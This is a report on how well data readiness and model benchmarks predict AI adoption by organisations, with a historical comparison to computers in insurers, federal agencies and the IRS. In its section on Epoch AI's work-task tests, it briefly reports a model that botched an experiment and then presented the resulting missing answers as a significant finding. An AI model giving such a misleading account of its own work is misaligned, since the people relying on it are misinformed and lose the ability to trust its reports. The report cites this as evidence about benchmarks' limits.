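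Data are also easy to blame after a project fails. A manager would probably rather cite old databases than a bad idea, and the reasons given differ between surveys. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. In Cloudera's own index, data quality was the most common explanation for disappointing returns, but only 22% gave it, while 16% cited cost overruns and 15% cited weak integration into people's work. To find out whether data were at fault, researchers would have to grade each project's data before it began, then compare the grades of projects that failed with those of projects that succeeded.

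### When readiness and adoption overlap

Some measures of readiness partly measure adoption. IDC's *AI for SMBs* (2026), a study of smaller businesses published by the analytics company SAS, scores how far organisations have moved from experimentation to scaled adoption and calls the result an AI readiness index. Firms with high scores will use more AI, because AI use is a large part of the score. Grades for single datasets can have the same problem. One item on the environmental data checklist in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) is whether anyone has already used the dataset in AI.

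Official survey questions about data analysis can overlap, less obviously, with questions about AI use. A firm that forecasts its sales with machine learning may answer yes to both. This overlap can produce a strong correlation between the answers without helping to forecast future AI adoption. Questions about digital records are safer, because a firm can keep such records for years without using any AI.

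Adopting AI can also lead an organisation to improve its data. Suppose the coastal company bought its leak-detection model first and installed most of its gauges because the model needed them. An economist who visited afterwards would find both good data and AI, and might easily conclude that the data came first. This seems to happen a lot. When Drexel and Precisely asked data leaders which technology trends were influencing their data programmes, 52% chose AI, the most common answer. And 47% of the Harvard Business Review respondents agreed that their organisation expected AI agents to solve its data quality problems. Forecasters therefore need to measure readiness well before an organisation adopts AI.

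### A study of Chinese firms

Academic measures have some of the same problems. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, followed more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022 and found that AI investment was associated with larger productivity gains in fields with high "domain AI readiness". They argue that such fields tend to have richer data, but their readiness measure is based on patents and includes no information about any firm's records.

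One measure uses the codes that patent offices assign to mark an invention's technical field. For each field, researchers count how often its code appears on the same patent as an AI code in a given year. They rank the fields by this count and give the top tenth a score of 1, the next tenth 0.9, and so on, with 0 for fields that never appear alongside AI. A firm's score is the average over its patents. In their example, a company has one patent in a field that scores 0.8, six in a field that scores 0.5 and three in a field that scores 0.6, which gives it 0.56. Two firms with the same patents would get the same score even if one kept all its records on paper.

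Zeng and colleagues compared this score with three signs of a firm's own commitment to AI: mentions of AI in its annual report, the share of its job adverts that asked for AI skills, and the value of its AI-related assets, a category that includes ordinary servers and websites. Firms with higher scores also had higher values on all three. But a maker of medical scanners and a cement company differ in many ways besides how close their fields are to AI, so the researchers also compared each firm with itself over time, using only the part of the score that changes because the field changes. The links with annual reports and assets disappeared. The link with hiring remained, but was less than a tenth as large.

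| Sign of commitment to AI | Comparing different firms | Comparing each firm with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in annual reports | 0.084 | −0.006 (no clear link) |
| Share of job adverts asking for AI skills | 0.499 | 0.046 |
| AI-related assets | 0.909 | 0.065 (no clear link) |

*Estimated change in each measure when the readiness score rises from 0 to 1, from Zeng and colleagues.*

The paper also combines the three in an index, for which the link appears to grow from 0.34 to 0.98. The index adds up the three parts after putting them on a common scale, and by the paper's own figures the link should be around 0.05 at most. A misprint or a coding error seems more likely than a real effect.

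Readiness may still have an influence even though the links disappear. Zeng and colleagues note that a firm's score changes little over time, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. They also accept that firms that are good at AI may file more AI patents and so raise their own scores. The productivity result held when they dropped every firm that had applied for an AI patent, but they report no such check for the link between readiness and a firm's commitment to AI.

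## How well do model benchmarks predict adoption?

Capability measures are more practical than measures of data readiness because anyone can look them up. Testers often publish scores within weeks of a model's release, and they don't need access to a company's databases.

There is also a good argument for starting from benchmarks. Even perfect records don't help an organisation if the model can't do the task, and models can do far more than they could a year or two ago. The Remote Labor Index tracks how often an AI agent can complete a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. Most organisations improve their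 records far more slowly than models have improved on this index. Better models may also weaken other obstacles to adoption. For example, a manager who holds back because someone has to check every answer will hold back less as mistakes become rarer.

### From a test score to a forecast

To turn capability into an adoption forecast, a forecaster lists the tasks in each occupation, judges which of them a model could do, and averages the results to get the occupation's exposure. The forecaster then assumes that exposure will lead to use.

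The best-known ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. It scores tasks from O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 800 American occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let people do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used these scores in a labour-market study in March 2026.

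Suppose a billing clerk at the inland water company spends 50% of the week drafting replies to customers (exposure score 1), 30% answering questions about accounts (0.5, because the model would need software that connects it to the billing records), and 20% sorting the post (0). The clerk's exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 65%. If the company employs as many pipe layers as clerks, and pipe layers have an exposure of 5%, the average exposure is 35%. A forecaster might then predict that AI's share of the work will rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 35%.

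The score of 0.5 assumes that somebody could build the extra software. It doesn't reflect whether software could read the company's billing records, so the forecaster has assumed data readiness without measuring it.

Newer tests rely less on this judgement and more on measured performance. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on the kind of work that professionals deliver. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize it and similar tests for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O*NET list, because AI's effects are so uneven across the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This choice of fields makes sense for tracking the best models, but it seems like a step backwards for forecasting adoption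 across an economy, since government offices and estate agents will also decide whether to use AI.

Another approach measures the length of task a model can finish. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and find the length at which it starts to fail too often. If that length keeps growing steadily, a forecaster can estimate when it will reach a day or a week. Models also seem to fail more often on longer tasks in real use. In a report on how people used Claude in November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would have taken a person longer. But Claude itself estimated the success rates by answering questions about the conversations, so they are rougher than scores from a test with known answers.

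All these methods estimate what AI could do, and they predict adoption only by assuming that use will follow. The evidence on that assumption is mixed.

### What happens when a better model comes out

Some of the best evidence that capability affects adoption comes from people who can switch models easily. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used its daily usage data from January to April 2025 to study three model releases. Use of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous version fell, while use of rival models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook comparable models without an obvious drop in their use, which suggests that developers were using AI more, not only switching suppliers.

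Total use of OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day over those months. Some of that growth may have come from developers who already used AI elsewhere. Fradkin's interpretation assumes that a model release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter from other services, as Fradkin acknowledges.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to a full year and added usage by firms on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The leading model on OpenRouter typically lasted only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. The usage-weighted median capability score of the models in use rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year, according to a passage from the 2026 journal version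 (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis) quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Many buyers moved to more capable models as prices fell, rather than getting the same quality for less.

Benchmark scores and use are much less closely linked when we compare particular models. In early 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at $1.25 per million tokens against $3. It also scored better on a coding benchmark, at 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Developers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. Google had capped use of the free version of Gemini, which probably explains part of the difference. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark missed, or worked more smoothly with popular coding tools.

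Demirer and colleagues also found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play mostly used much weaker ones. A higher benchmark score may do little to increase use for translation, because cheap models already do the job well enough. A forecaster who extrapolated from the best model's score would miss this.

The bigger limitation is that these data include only people and organizations that already use AI. If the coastal water company switched models, the change would appear in the figures the same day. The inland company would not appear because it has never connected a model to anything.

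### Price and use on Anthropic's platform

If price were the main barrier to AI adoption, businesses would use AI mostly for cheap tasks. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, using a million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and businesses' software. Anthropic charges these customers by the token, so tasks with long inputs or answers cost more.

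More expensive tasks tended to be used more. Computing and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but accounted for 44% of use. Appel and colleagues then compared tasks within the same broad occupational group, adjusting for how people tended to work with Claude on them. In that comparison, a task that cost 1% more had 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. Cost explained 2.5% of the variation that remained after these adjustments, and Appel and colleagues call the estimate preliminary.

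The report concludes that businesses choose tasks mainly by whether Claude can do them well and whether doing them is worth much more than the fee. This is a reasonable reading, but the report reaches it by elimination, without measuring how good Claude is at each task. Elsewhere, it lists ease of deployment alongside capability and value. Coding scores well on all three, partly because software teams already keep their code in central repositories.

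The small effect of price may also partly reflect differences in task value. Complicated tasks use more tokens and tend to be more valuable. In a later report, Anthropic matched conversations to the occupations that usually do the work, and found that marketing managers earned about twice as much as editors, while conversations about the managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. If customers pay more for tasks that are worth more, price will appear to have little effect even if they are sensitive to it. Appel and colleagues adjusted for broad occupation but not for the value of each task.

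Demirer and colleagues got a much larger figure by comparing companies that sell access to the same model at different prices. They estimated that a 1% higher price reduced use by slightly more than 1%. This is unsurprising, because customers care more about price when they can buy an identical product elsewhere. Neither figure measures how many more organisations would use AI if all of it became cheaper.

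The Anthropic sample has other limits. It covers customers who account for about half of businesses' use of Claude through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic had promoted Claude as especially good at coding, so firms with other needs may have chosen other providers. The researchers counted exchanges, so one busy customer can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Firms that considered Claude and decided against it left no records, although their reasons would be especially useful to a forecaster.

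### The gap between possible and actual use

Exposure scores do match the pattern of use in one respect, since people rarely use Claude for work that a language model can't speed up. In Anthropic's labour-market study, 97% of observed Claude use went to tasks that score 0.5 or 1, and 68% went to tasks that score 1.

Forecasters need to know how often people use AI for a task once a model can do it, and people often don't. Language models could help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations by the Eloundou ratings, but observed exposure, Anthropic's measure of actual use, was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of American workers were in occupations such as cook or lifeguard, where Claude use was too rare to register.

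The gap between 94% and 33% partly reflects how Anthropic measured use. Tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude get full weight, while tasks they do together with Claude get half weight. If computing workers used Claude on every possible task but always stayed involved, their observed exposure would still be only about 47%. Anthropic also can't see work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. On the other hand, the Eloundou ratings reflect the models of early 2023, so the share of work that AI could speed up is probably higher now.

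Another Anthropic study asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and analysed about 9,700 of the answers. In most occupations, the users' estimates fell between observed exposure and the theoretical figure. We might expect them to be below the theoretical figure, since it is harder for AI to do a task alone than to make a person twice as fast. The respondents were also unusual, as about 30% of them worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

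People in jobs that were already highly exposed expected about the same increase over the next year as everyone else. Exposure might therefore help rank occupations by current use but not show where use will grow fastest, though this is based on users' expectations rather than measured growth.

Anthropic suggests several reasons why people don't use AI for feasible tasks, including legal limits, the need for particular software, the need for a person to check the work, and weaknesses in the models. For example, the task of authorising a repeat prescription and telling the pharmacy scores 1, and Anthropic agrees that a model could speed it up, but had never seen Claude do it, presumably because of the rules and software around prescriptions. The gap between feasible and actual use is evidence against forecasting from capability alone, but because Anthropic didn't measure how much each reason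 contributes, it isn't yet evidence for forecasting from data readiness.

### Equal scores, unequal work

Benchmarks can also be misleading about how useful a model will be to a particular organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the criteria Epoch would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

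In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A score of 65% may therefore be worth much less than two-thirds of a finished job, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. An organisation can change its behaviour quite suddenly once a model's work is good enough. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

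The November results show how much benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, with Fable 5.2 at 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in the new round met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

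A month earlier, the index had matched performance on Epoch's work tasks more closely. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, and the two models also did about equally well on Epoch's tasks. Both models' successors then gained several points on the index. If Epoch kept its tasks the same, Fable's successor did much better on them than Fable 5.1 had, while Astra's successor did not improve.

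One reason may be that an index averages very different skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Other tests can even reverse the order. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark despite its weakness in software engineering.

Epoch is a small research organisation whose staff wrote and graded the tasks, and a law firm or a water company might see a different gap or none. Because both models fell short on every task, the 17-point gap made no difference to whether Epoch could hand over a whole task. It would affect how much correcting the staff have to do, and so probably how often they use the model.

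### Forecasting timing, tasks and organisations

Benchmarks are only moderately useful for predicting when adoption will surge. A strong new model attracts existing users within weeks, but a surge in first-time use may depend more on how people get access to a model than on its score. Developers had already had access to similar models for months when ChatGPT launched, but payments for AI jumped after it let anyone use one by typing into a web page.

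More recent model releases have had little visible effect on official US adoption figures. The Census Bureau's measure of the share of firms using AI kept rising fairly steadily through 2026 while successive models set new records. Noise in the fortnightly data could hide small jumps, but a forecaster would have learned little from release dates about when firms started using AI. Epoch's pass mark may explain why, because a model can improve for a long time before anyone gives it a task, then cross the threshold between one version and the next. Capability seems to be a better guide to the general direction of adoption over several years, provided the forecaster has another way to set the ceiling.

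Model capability predicts which tasks people will use AI for much better than it predicts how much of the feasible work they will hand over. It correctly predicts use for coding and writing, but it is more reliable for identifying tasks where people will rarely use language models, such as laying pipe. Between August and November 2025, the ten most common tasks rose from 28% to 32% of business traffic in Anthropic's data, so use became more concentrated even as models became able to do a wider range of work.

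The products built around a model also affect adoption, and tests of the model alone can miss their effect. The share of Claude conversations that involved searching databases and other electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% between early 2025 and August of that year, after Anthropic added web search. Depth of use can also differ between products that run the same model. Anthropic later rated how much people left to Claude's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, and among conversations with Sonnet, the rating was 0.26 points higher in its coding tool than in its chat and office products.

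*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of American lawyers, compares results on a benchmark for legal AI agents with demand for law firms in each specialty. The study finds no systematic sign that demand fell faster after 2022 in the specialties where AI scored best. This counts against a simple forecast that work moves to AI wherever scores are high. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because a law firm could use AI heavily and still bill as many hours.

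Benchmarks are worst at predicting which organisations will adopt, so forecasters have to rely on exposure instead. This can work well at a large scale. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person between American states. A 1% higher share was associated with 0.36% higher use. This is partly because programmers use a tool that is popular for programming, but a forecaster who knew only each state's mix of jobs would still have predicted much of the variation.

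Forecasters can't use job exposure to predict which of two similar firms, such as two publishers, will adopt AI. Even in the information sector, which includes software and publishing and has many highly exposed jobs, most firms were not yet using AI in May 2026.

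## What decided how fast computers spread through large bureaucracies?

We can test data readiness as a predictor against the spread of computers through large organisations. Offices that kept their records on punched cards were among the first to buy computers in the 1950s. By the early 1990s, banks and insurers, which had decades of digital records, were among the slowest to move to the next kind of computer. Data readiness therefore looks like a good predictor of how early an organisation first buys computers, but a poor predictor of how soon it replaces them with a new kind.

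### What punched cards gave to computers

A punched card records facts as holes in fixed positions. For example, one group of columns might always hold the policy number and another the premium due. Once a clerk has punched the cards, a machine can sort them by any of these fields, count them and add up the amounts. Census officials used cards to tabulate the American census of 1890, and from the 1930s the US government kept workers' social security records on them. *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry* (Yates, 1993) traces life insurers' interest in the cards back to 1890. Some insurers already had over a million policies, many of them due to run for decades.

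The early machines handled only numbers, so they were useful for statistics but not for letters and bills. Insurers pressed the manufacturers to add printing and then alphabetic characters, and both were available by the end of the 1920s. By the early 1950s a small but growing number of firms printed their regular premium bills from cards.

The most obvious advantage of a card file was that its data was already machine-readable. In 1947 J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the inventors of the Univac, one of the first computers on sale to businesses, offered to develop one for the Prudential Insurance Company. They expected typists to enter policy records directly onto magnetic tape. If an insurer had a million policies with 240 characters in each record, a typist entering 10,000 characters an hour would need 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of work, before anyone had checked for mistakes.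 The Prudential's contract instead included devices to copy cards to tape and tape to cards, and Eckert and Mauchly's company agreed that typing in large amounts of data would be inefficient.

Card work had also forced insurers to break clerical jobs into exact steps, since each machine did only one sort, count or sum at a time. Yates found that insurers almost always used early computers for jobs that card machines already did, or for several such jobs merged. In 1964, after a decade of computer use, sending out premium bills was still the most common application in life insurance.

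Finally, companies that rented punched-card machines could put that money toward a computer. Metropolitan Life, then the world's largest insurer, put its actuarial statistics on its first Univac in 1954. The card machines for this work cost $225,000 a year to rent, and the firm expected the savings on rent and clerks to pay for the computer in four years. The Equitable Life Insurance Company of Iowa chose an IBM 650 because the rent would be about the same as for the card equipment it replaced. It didn't compare other makers' machines.

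Punched cards even influenced which computers insurers chose. The Univac was technically ahead, but it used magnetic tape, and managers were wary of records that nobody could see. The IBM 650, which arrived at the end of 1954, was smaller and less powerful, but it read and wrote punched cards. Only two of the more than 20 computers that insurers installed in 1955 were Univacs. By early 1959, according to a consultant's list, insurers of all kinds had 57 IBM 650s and seven of the large Univacs. Price was part of the reason, since a 650 rented for $3,250 a month and Metropolitan Life paid $1.5 million for its second and third Univacs.

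For most of the period from 1946 to 1954, however, large insurers had the card files, money and interest to adopt a computer but no machine to buy. Edmund Berkeley, a mathematician at the Prudential, drew up specifications for one in November 1946. The Prudential signed a development contract in 1947 and a purchase contract in 1948, for delivery in June 1950, but Eckert and Mauchly, who were building the machine, kept missing their deadlines. Remington Rand bought their company in 1950, decided that the agreed price was far too low, and got out of the contract in 1951 by threatening a long lawsuit. No insurer received a Univac until 1954.

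Insurers also gained from reorganising their records. Between 1948 and 1952 a committee of the Society of Actuaries worked out how an insurer might use a computer for premium billing. Its plan merged ten sets of cards and files into three cards per policy, and much of the gain in performance came from this merging, before any electronic computing. Franklin Life, which had about 1% as many policies as Metropolitan Life, went further. It merged twelve files into two on its Univac and kept no punched cards as a backup. Because it was so small, it had to put many jobs on the machine to justify the cost. Metropolitan Life had far more data but used its computer less deeply at first. It could justify the cost with a single job, so it had less reason to reorganise.

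### Computers in the US government

The American government was an even earlier customer. The first eight Univacs, delivered from 1951 to 1953, went to government agencies (including the Census Bureau), universities and a sales centre. Old equipment stayed in use alongside the new, and a Census Bureau photograph dated 1960 shows the electronic machines the bureau used to sort and count punched cards.

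Officials began counting these computers early. The inventories appear in the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962), a record of hearings, and in the National Bureau of Standards' *Computers in the Federal Government* (1977).

| Date | Computers in federal agencies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1959 testimony | Over 175, in business and management work only | House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service |
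| June 1960 | 524 | House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service |
| June 1962 | 1,006 (estimate) | House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service |
| Fiscal year 1975 | Over 8,000 | National Bureau of Standards |

The number almost doubled in the two years to 1962, or nearly 40% a year. From 1962 to 1975 it grew by about 17% a year, and in the last six of those years by a little over 10%. The inventory counts machines, and a single agency can have hundreds, so this slowdown may not be the upper part of an S-shaped curve of adoption by agencies. Edward Mahoney of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1959 that electronic methods already affected almost every major activity with large volumes of paperwork. If he was right, most agencies that were going to adopt computers had done so by then, and later growth came mainly from agencies using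 them more.

Mahoney's 1962 testimony gives an example of how digital records led to further uses. The Veterans' Administration had started producing its payment data on magnetic tape. The Treasury used the tape in Chicago to print the cheques, then used tapes from that process in Washington to record each payment and match it to the cashed cheque. This was only a plan in 1959, but by 1962 it was running and the Treasury had extended the matching system to postal money orders, with the same staff and equipment. Each step was cheaper because somebody else had already put the data on tape.

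The federal government's share of all American computers fell from 10% in 1967 to 4.5% in 1975, because the national total more than quintupled while the federal total slightly more than doubled. Its share by value fell much less, from almost 13% in 1970 to about 11% in 1975. The average federal computer system was worth about $500,000, compared with about $190,000 nationally. A forecaster could therefore describe the government as falling behind in the number of computers or as roughly holding its place in their value.

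Card files don't fully explain why the government started early. The Defense Department had more computers than any other agency. The House committee left it and the atomic energy and space agencies out of the hearings because they had so many. These agencies had large budgets and a lot of calculation to do, whatever the state of their paperwork.

### Falling prices

In 1967 the economist Gregory Chow examined how far falling prices could explain the growth in the stock of American computers between the mid-1950s and mid-1960s. His explanation resembles today's forecasts of AI adoption from model capability.

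The difficulty is that a computer in 1965 was a very different product from one in 1955. Chow compared the rents of different models with three measures of performance, which were how fast a machine multiplied, how much its memory held and how quickly it could retrieve something from memory. This gave an estimate of what a machine of constant quality would have cost each year. The answer fell by about a fifth a year, so after a decade the same computing cost roughly a tenth as much. (The official American economic accounts, by contrast, assumed until 1985 that computer prices had never changed.)

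Chow then fitted an S-shaped growth curve with a ceiling that rises as the price falls. In simplified form,

ln Yₜ − ln Yₜ₋₁ = a (ln Y*ₜ − ln Yₜ₋₁)

Here Y is the stock of computers, Y* is the ceiling, or the stock that users would eventually want at the current price, and a is the fraction of the gap between Y and Y*, measured in logarithms, that users close each year. As an invented example, suppose the stock is 100, the ceiling is 1,000 and a is 0.25. The stock grows to about 178 in the first year. If the price stays the same, the stock reaches about 274 in the second year. If the price instead falls by 20%, and each 1% off the price raises the ceiling by about 1.5%, the ceiling rises to about 1,400 and the stock reaches about 298. A steadily falling price can keep growth fast for years because it keeps raising the ceiling.

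Chow found that this kind of model fitted the growth of computers well, which is good evidence that a price forecast can predict the number of machines. The popularity of the cheap IBM 650 among insurers also supports this. But the study had only about a decade of yearly figures, and almost everything that could help computers spread improved during that decade. Printers got faster, programmers became easier to find, and firms could watch others try the machines first, so the data can't separate the effect of falling prices from these other influences.

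Hardware was also only part of what users paid for. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, note that it has usually made up between a fifth and a quarter of a large computing centre's budget. At that share, halving hardware prices would cut the total cost by only about a tenth. Most of the rest goes to people and software, whose costs fall much more slowly.

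### The cost of adapting old systems

Bresnahan and Greenstein studied the next big change in business computing, the move from mainframes to client/server systems. Until the late 1980s, a large organisation typically ran its main work on a mainframe, a powerful central computer that staff reached through simple terminals. Client/server computing split this work between personal computers, which handled the screens and simple analysis, and servers, which were shared computers smaller than mainframes that held the records. The trade press expected the organisations with the most complicated systems to switch first, because they complained most about mainframes and had the most to gain.

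Bresnahan and Greenstein used yearly surveys of American computing centres to follow 12,545 establishments from 1989 to the end of 1994. All of them had a mainframe in 1989, and together they made up close to 60% of such users in the country. The study described each establishment by the software it ran in 1989, before the change had really begun, and estimated how long it took to install its first server and to remove its last mainframe.

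By the end of 1994 about 60% of the establishments had bought some server hardware, broadly defined, but only 15% had given up mainframes. These shares are slightly too low, because some establishments dropped out of the surveys before then. Even so, most organisations had added servers while keeping their mainframes. Total mainframe capacity kept growing, though more slowly, and most of the growth in server capacity came from establishments that already had servers.

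Establishments switched to servers in nearly the opposite order to the one the trade press expected. Scientific and engineering users went first. Their programs did a lot of arithmetic, but few other people's jobs depended on the details of how those programs worked. Establishments with complex databases, many connected users and programs written by their own staff were the slowest to start. In these complex settings, an increase of about 25 percentage points in the share of software written in-house delayed the first server by 10% to 15%, but the same increase made no clear difference in simple settings.

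Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that computers also needed co-invention, the work users must do to make a technology useful to them, such as redesigning jobs and procedures around it. A bank's computer system determines what a cashier can see and who may approve a loan, so replacing the system means working out those rules again. Bresnahan and Greenstein sort industries into a vanguard with about 20% of establishments, a middle group with 35%, and a rearguard with 45%, which included banks, insurers, and state and local governments.

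Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Establishments with a lot of in-house software weren't slow to remove their last mainframe, which is evidence against the idea that computing managers resisted change to protect their jobs. Establishments that relied heavily on the mainframe maker's own software started later but didn't clearly finish later. Late finishes were most clearly associated with independent firms' software that ran on only one kind of mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein suggest that these firms often had too few customers to make rewriting their products worthwhile, so a manager who was ready to switch could still have to wait for a small supplier.

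Each surveyed manager named only about thirty important programs, so the study's measures of complexity are rough. Bresnahan and Greenstein also didn't directly measure how much each establishment would gain from switching. They infer that switching costs determined who moved first because the slowest industries seemed to have the most to gain, but a bank might have valued a mainframe's reliability for good reasons that the trade press ignored. And since every establishment already had a mainframe, the study can't compare organisations that had digital records with ones that didn't.

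### When early records systems become an obstacle

An early start can leave an organisation with a system that is hard to replace. In 1895 an actuary at the Prudential invented a card sorter better than anything Hollerith sold, and in 1901 the Actuarial Society of America chose it for a study of deaths across many insurers. The Prudential then kept using it for about three decades, although it was incompatible with other firms' machines. When Eckert and Mauchly proposed a computer for the Prudential's premium billing in 1947, the firm hadn't yet moved that billing to standard card equipment, and they suggested starting with that. The Prudential had led in sorting cards but was not the firm most prepared for a computer, though Yates doesn't say that the old sorter caused the delay.

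The best-known example of this problem is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In the 1960s it gathered taxpayers' accounts into master files on magnetic tape at a computing centre in West Virginia. Each taxpayer had one account under one identifying number. Regional offices turned paper returns into tape records, and the centre updated the individual accounts weekly. On most measures of digital records, the IRS would have ranked near the top of large organisations.

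The weekly runs became a problem once people expected faster answers. An official on the phone to a taxpayer might be looking at an account several days out of date. The programs that updated the accounts were written in assembly language, which is hard to read and specific to one type of computer, and they incorporated decades of changes in tax law. Many other IRS systems depended on their output, and the agency had to process returns every spring whether or not a replacement was ready.

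In the late 1980s the IRS started a programme called Tax Systems Modernization. By 1997 it had spent more than $3 billion, and its technology chief admitted that parts of the new systems didn't work. The IRS then tried a more gradual approach. From 2004 a new database, the Customer Account Data Engine, handled the simplest returns, while the rest stayed on the old master file. Keeping the two systems in step was expensive, and after about five years the IRS changed course again, with a project to build a single database fed by the master file. In 2012 it moved from weekly to daily updates. The old programs still did much of the central work at the start of the 2020s.

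The IRS's records were complete, consistent and digital throughout, but they were hard to reach except through programs that the agency couldn't easily change. Under the definition of data readiness that includes access as well as quality, the master file was very ready for weekly tax processing but quite unready for almost anything else.

The threshold model needs a correction to describe such cases. It treats the full value of a task as the gain from a new technology, but an organisation that already does the task by machine gains only the improvement. Suppose a computer is worth 100 to each of three insurers and costs 30. One insurer has paper files that would cost 80 to convert, so it would lose 10 by buying. The next has card files that need no conversion and already provide 60 of the value, so it gains 40, pays 30 and comes out ahead by 10. The last has such an efficient card system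 that it already gets 75. It would gain 25, pay 30 and lose 5, so it waits. The insurer with middling preparation buys first. (These numbers are also invented, but Metropolitan Life chose its actuarial work as a severe test of the Univac precisely because the card operation was already so efficient.)

### What a forecaster would have got right in 1955 and 1985

A forecaster in 1955 who knew only which organisations kept large card files could have predicted the early buyers of computers fairly well. Insurers made up a third of commercial computer customers that year, according to a government study that Yates cites, and federal agencies with a lot of paperwork had started even earlier. The forecaster would also have guessed the early uses, since insurers mostly moved their card work to the new machines.

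An organization's size would also have predicted early computer adoption well. The eight Univacs that Remington Rand shipped in 1954 went to two government agencies, US Steel (which took two), DuPont, General Electric, Metropolitan Life and Franklin Life. Most of these were very large and could easily afford a computer. Franklin Life was the exception, and it bought one because its business was growing so fast that it feared it couldn't keep up. Nobody seems to have compared firms that used punched cards with otherwise similar firms that didn't, so it's hard to say how much the cards mattered apart from size.

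The forecaster would probably have estimated far too few computers, perhaps by assuming about one for each large card room. By 1975 minicomputers, which were small and relatively cheap, made up about 55% of the federal inventory, and many of them controlled equipment or handled communications, work that had never been done on cards. Falling prices created new uses, and a model like Chow's would have allowed for at least some of that growth.

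In 1985, organisations such as banks and insurers held the most digital records. A forecaster who ranked organisations by their amount of digital data would have expected these to move to client/server computing first, but they were among the last. Forecasting from prices and performance would have predicted the order no better, and might have led someone to expect mainframes to disappear within a few years, as technologists did. A better guide would have been how many other systems and jobs depended on the existing records, though this would have been much harder for an outsider to discover than the number of computers.

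### How far the comparison with AI holds

The actuaries' finding about merging files probably carries over to AI, because searching ten inconsistent files for one customer is much the same problem for a model as it was for a computer in 1952. The actuaries' committee also kept a typed card for each policy because courts and regulators might not accept an invisible record on magnetic tape. Organisations that use AI today often keep a person in the process for a similar reason.

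Other parts of the comparison do not hold. Computers in the 1950s could use only facts that someone had coded into fixed fields, not typed notes or letters. Language models can often use such text directly, and they may also help rewrite old programs, which would reduce the obstacle the IRS faced. If so, forecasts based on this history may overestimate how much preparation organisations will need.

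Trying AI for the first time also takes much less money and preparation than trying a computer did. An insurer in 1954 needed a large computer budget, a trained team and usually a committee that had studied the question for years, so its first use of a computer was already a serious commitment to putting its own records on it. An employee today can open a chatbot for free, sometimes without the firm's knowledge. The first use of AI usually involves no such commitment, so the history of computers is a better guide to deep uses of AI than to the number of firms that use it at all.

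## Do companies with better data adopt AI earlier?

Companies that keep their information in digital form and do more with it are somewhat more likely to adopt AI early. Well-managed companies are also more likely to use AI, so it is hard to tell how much the data itself matters.

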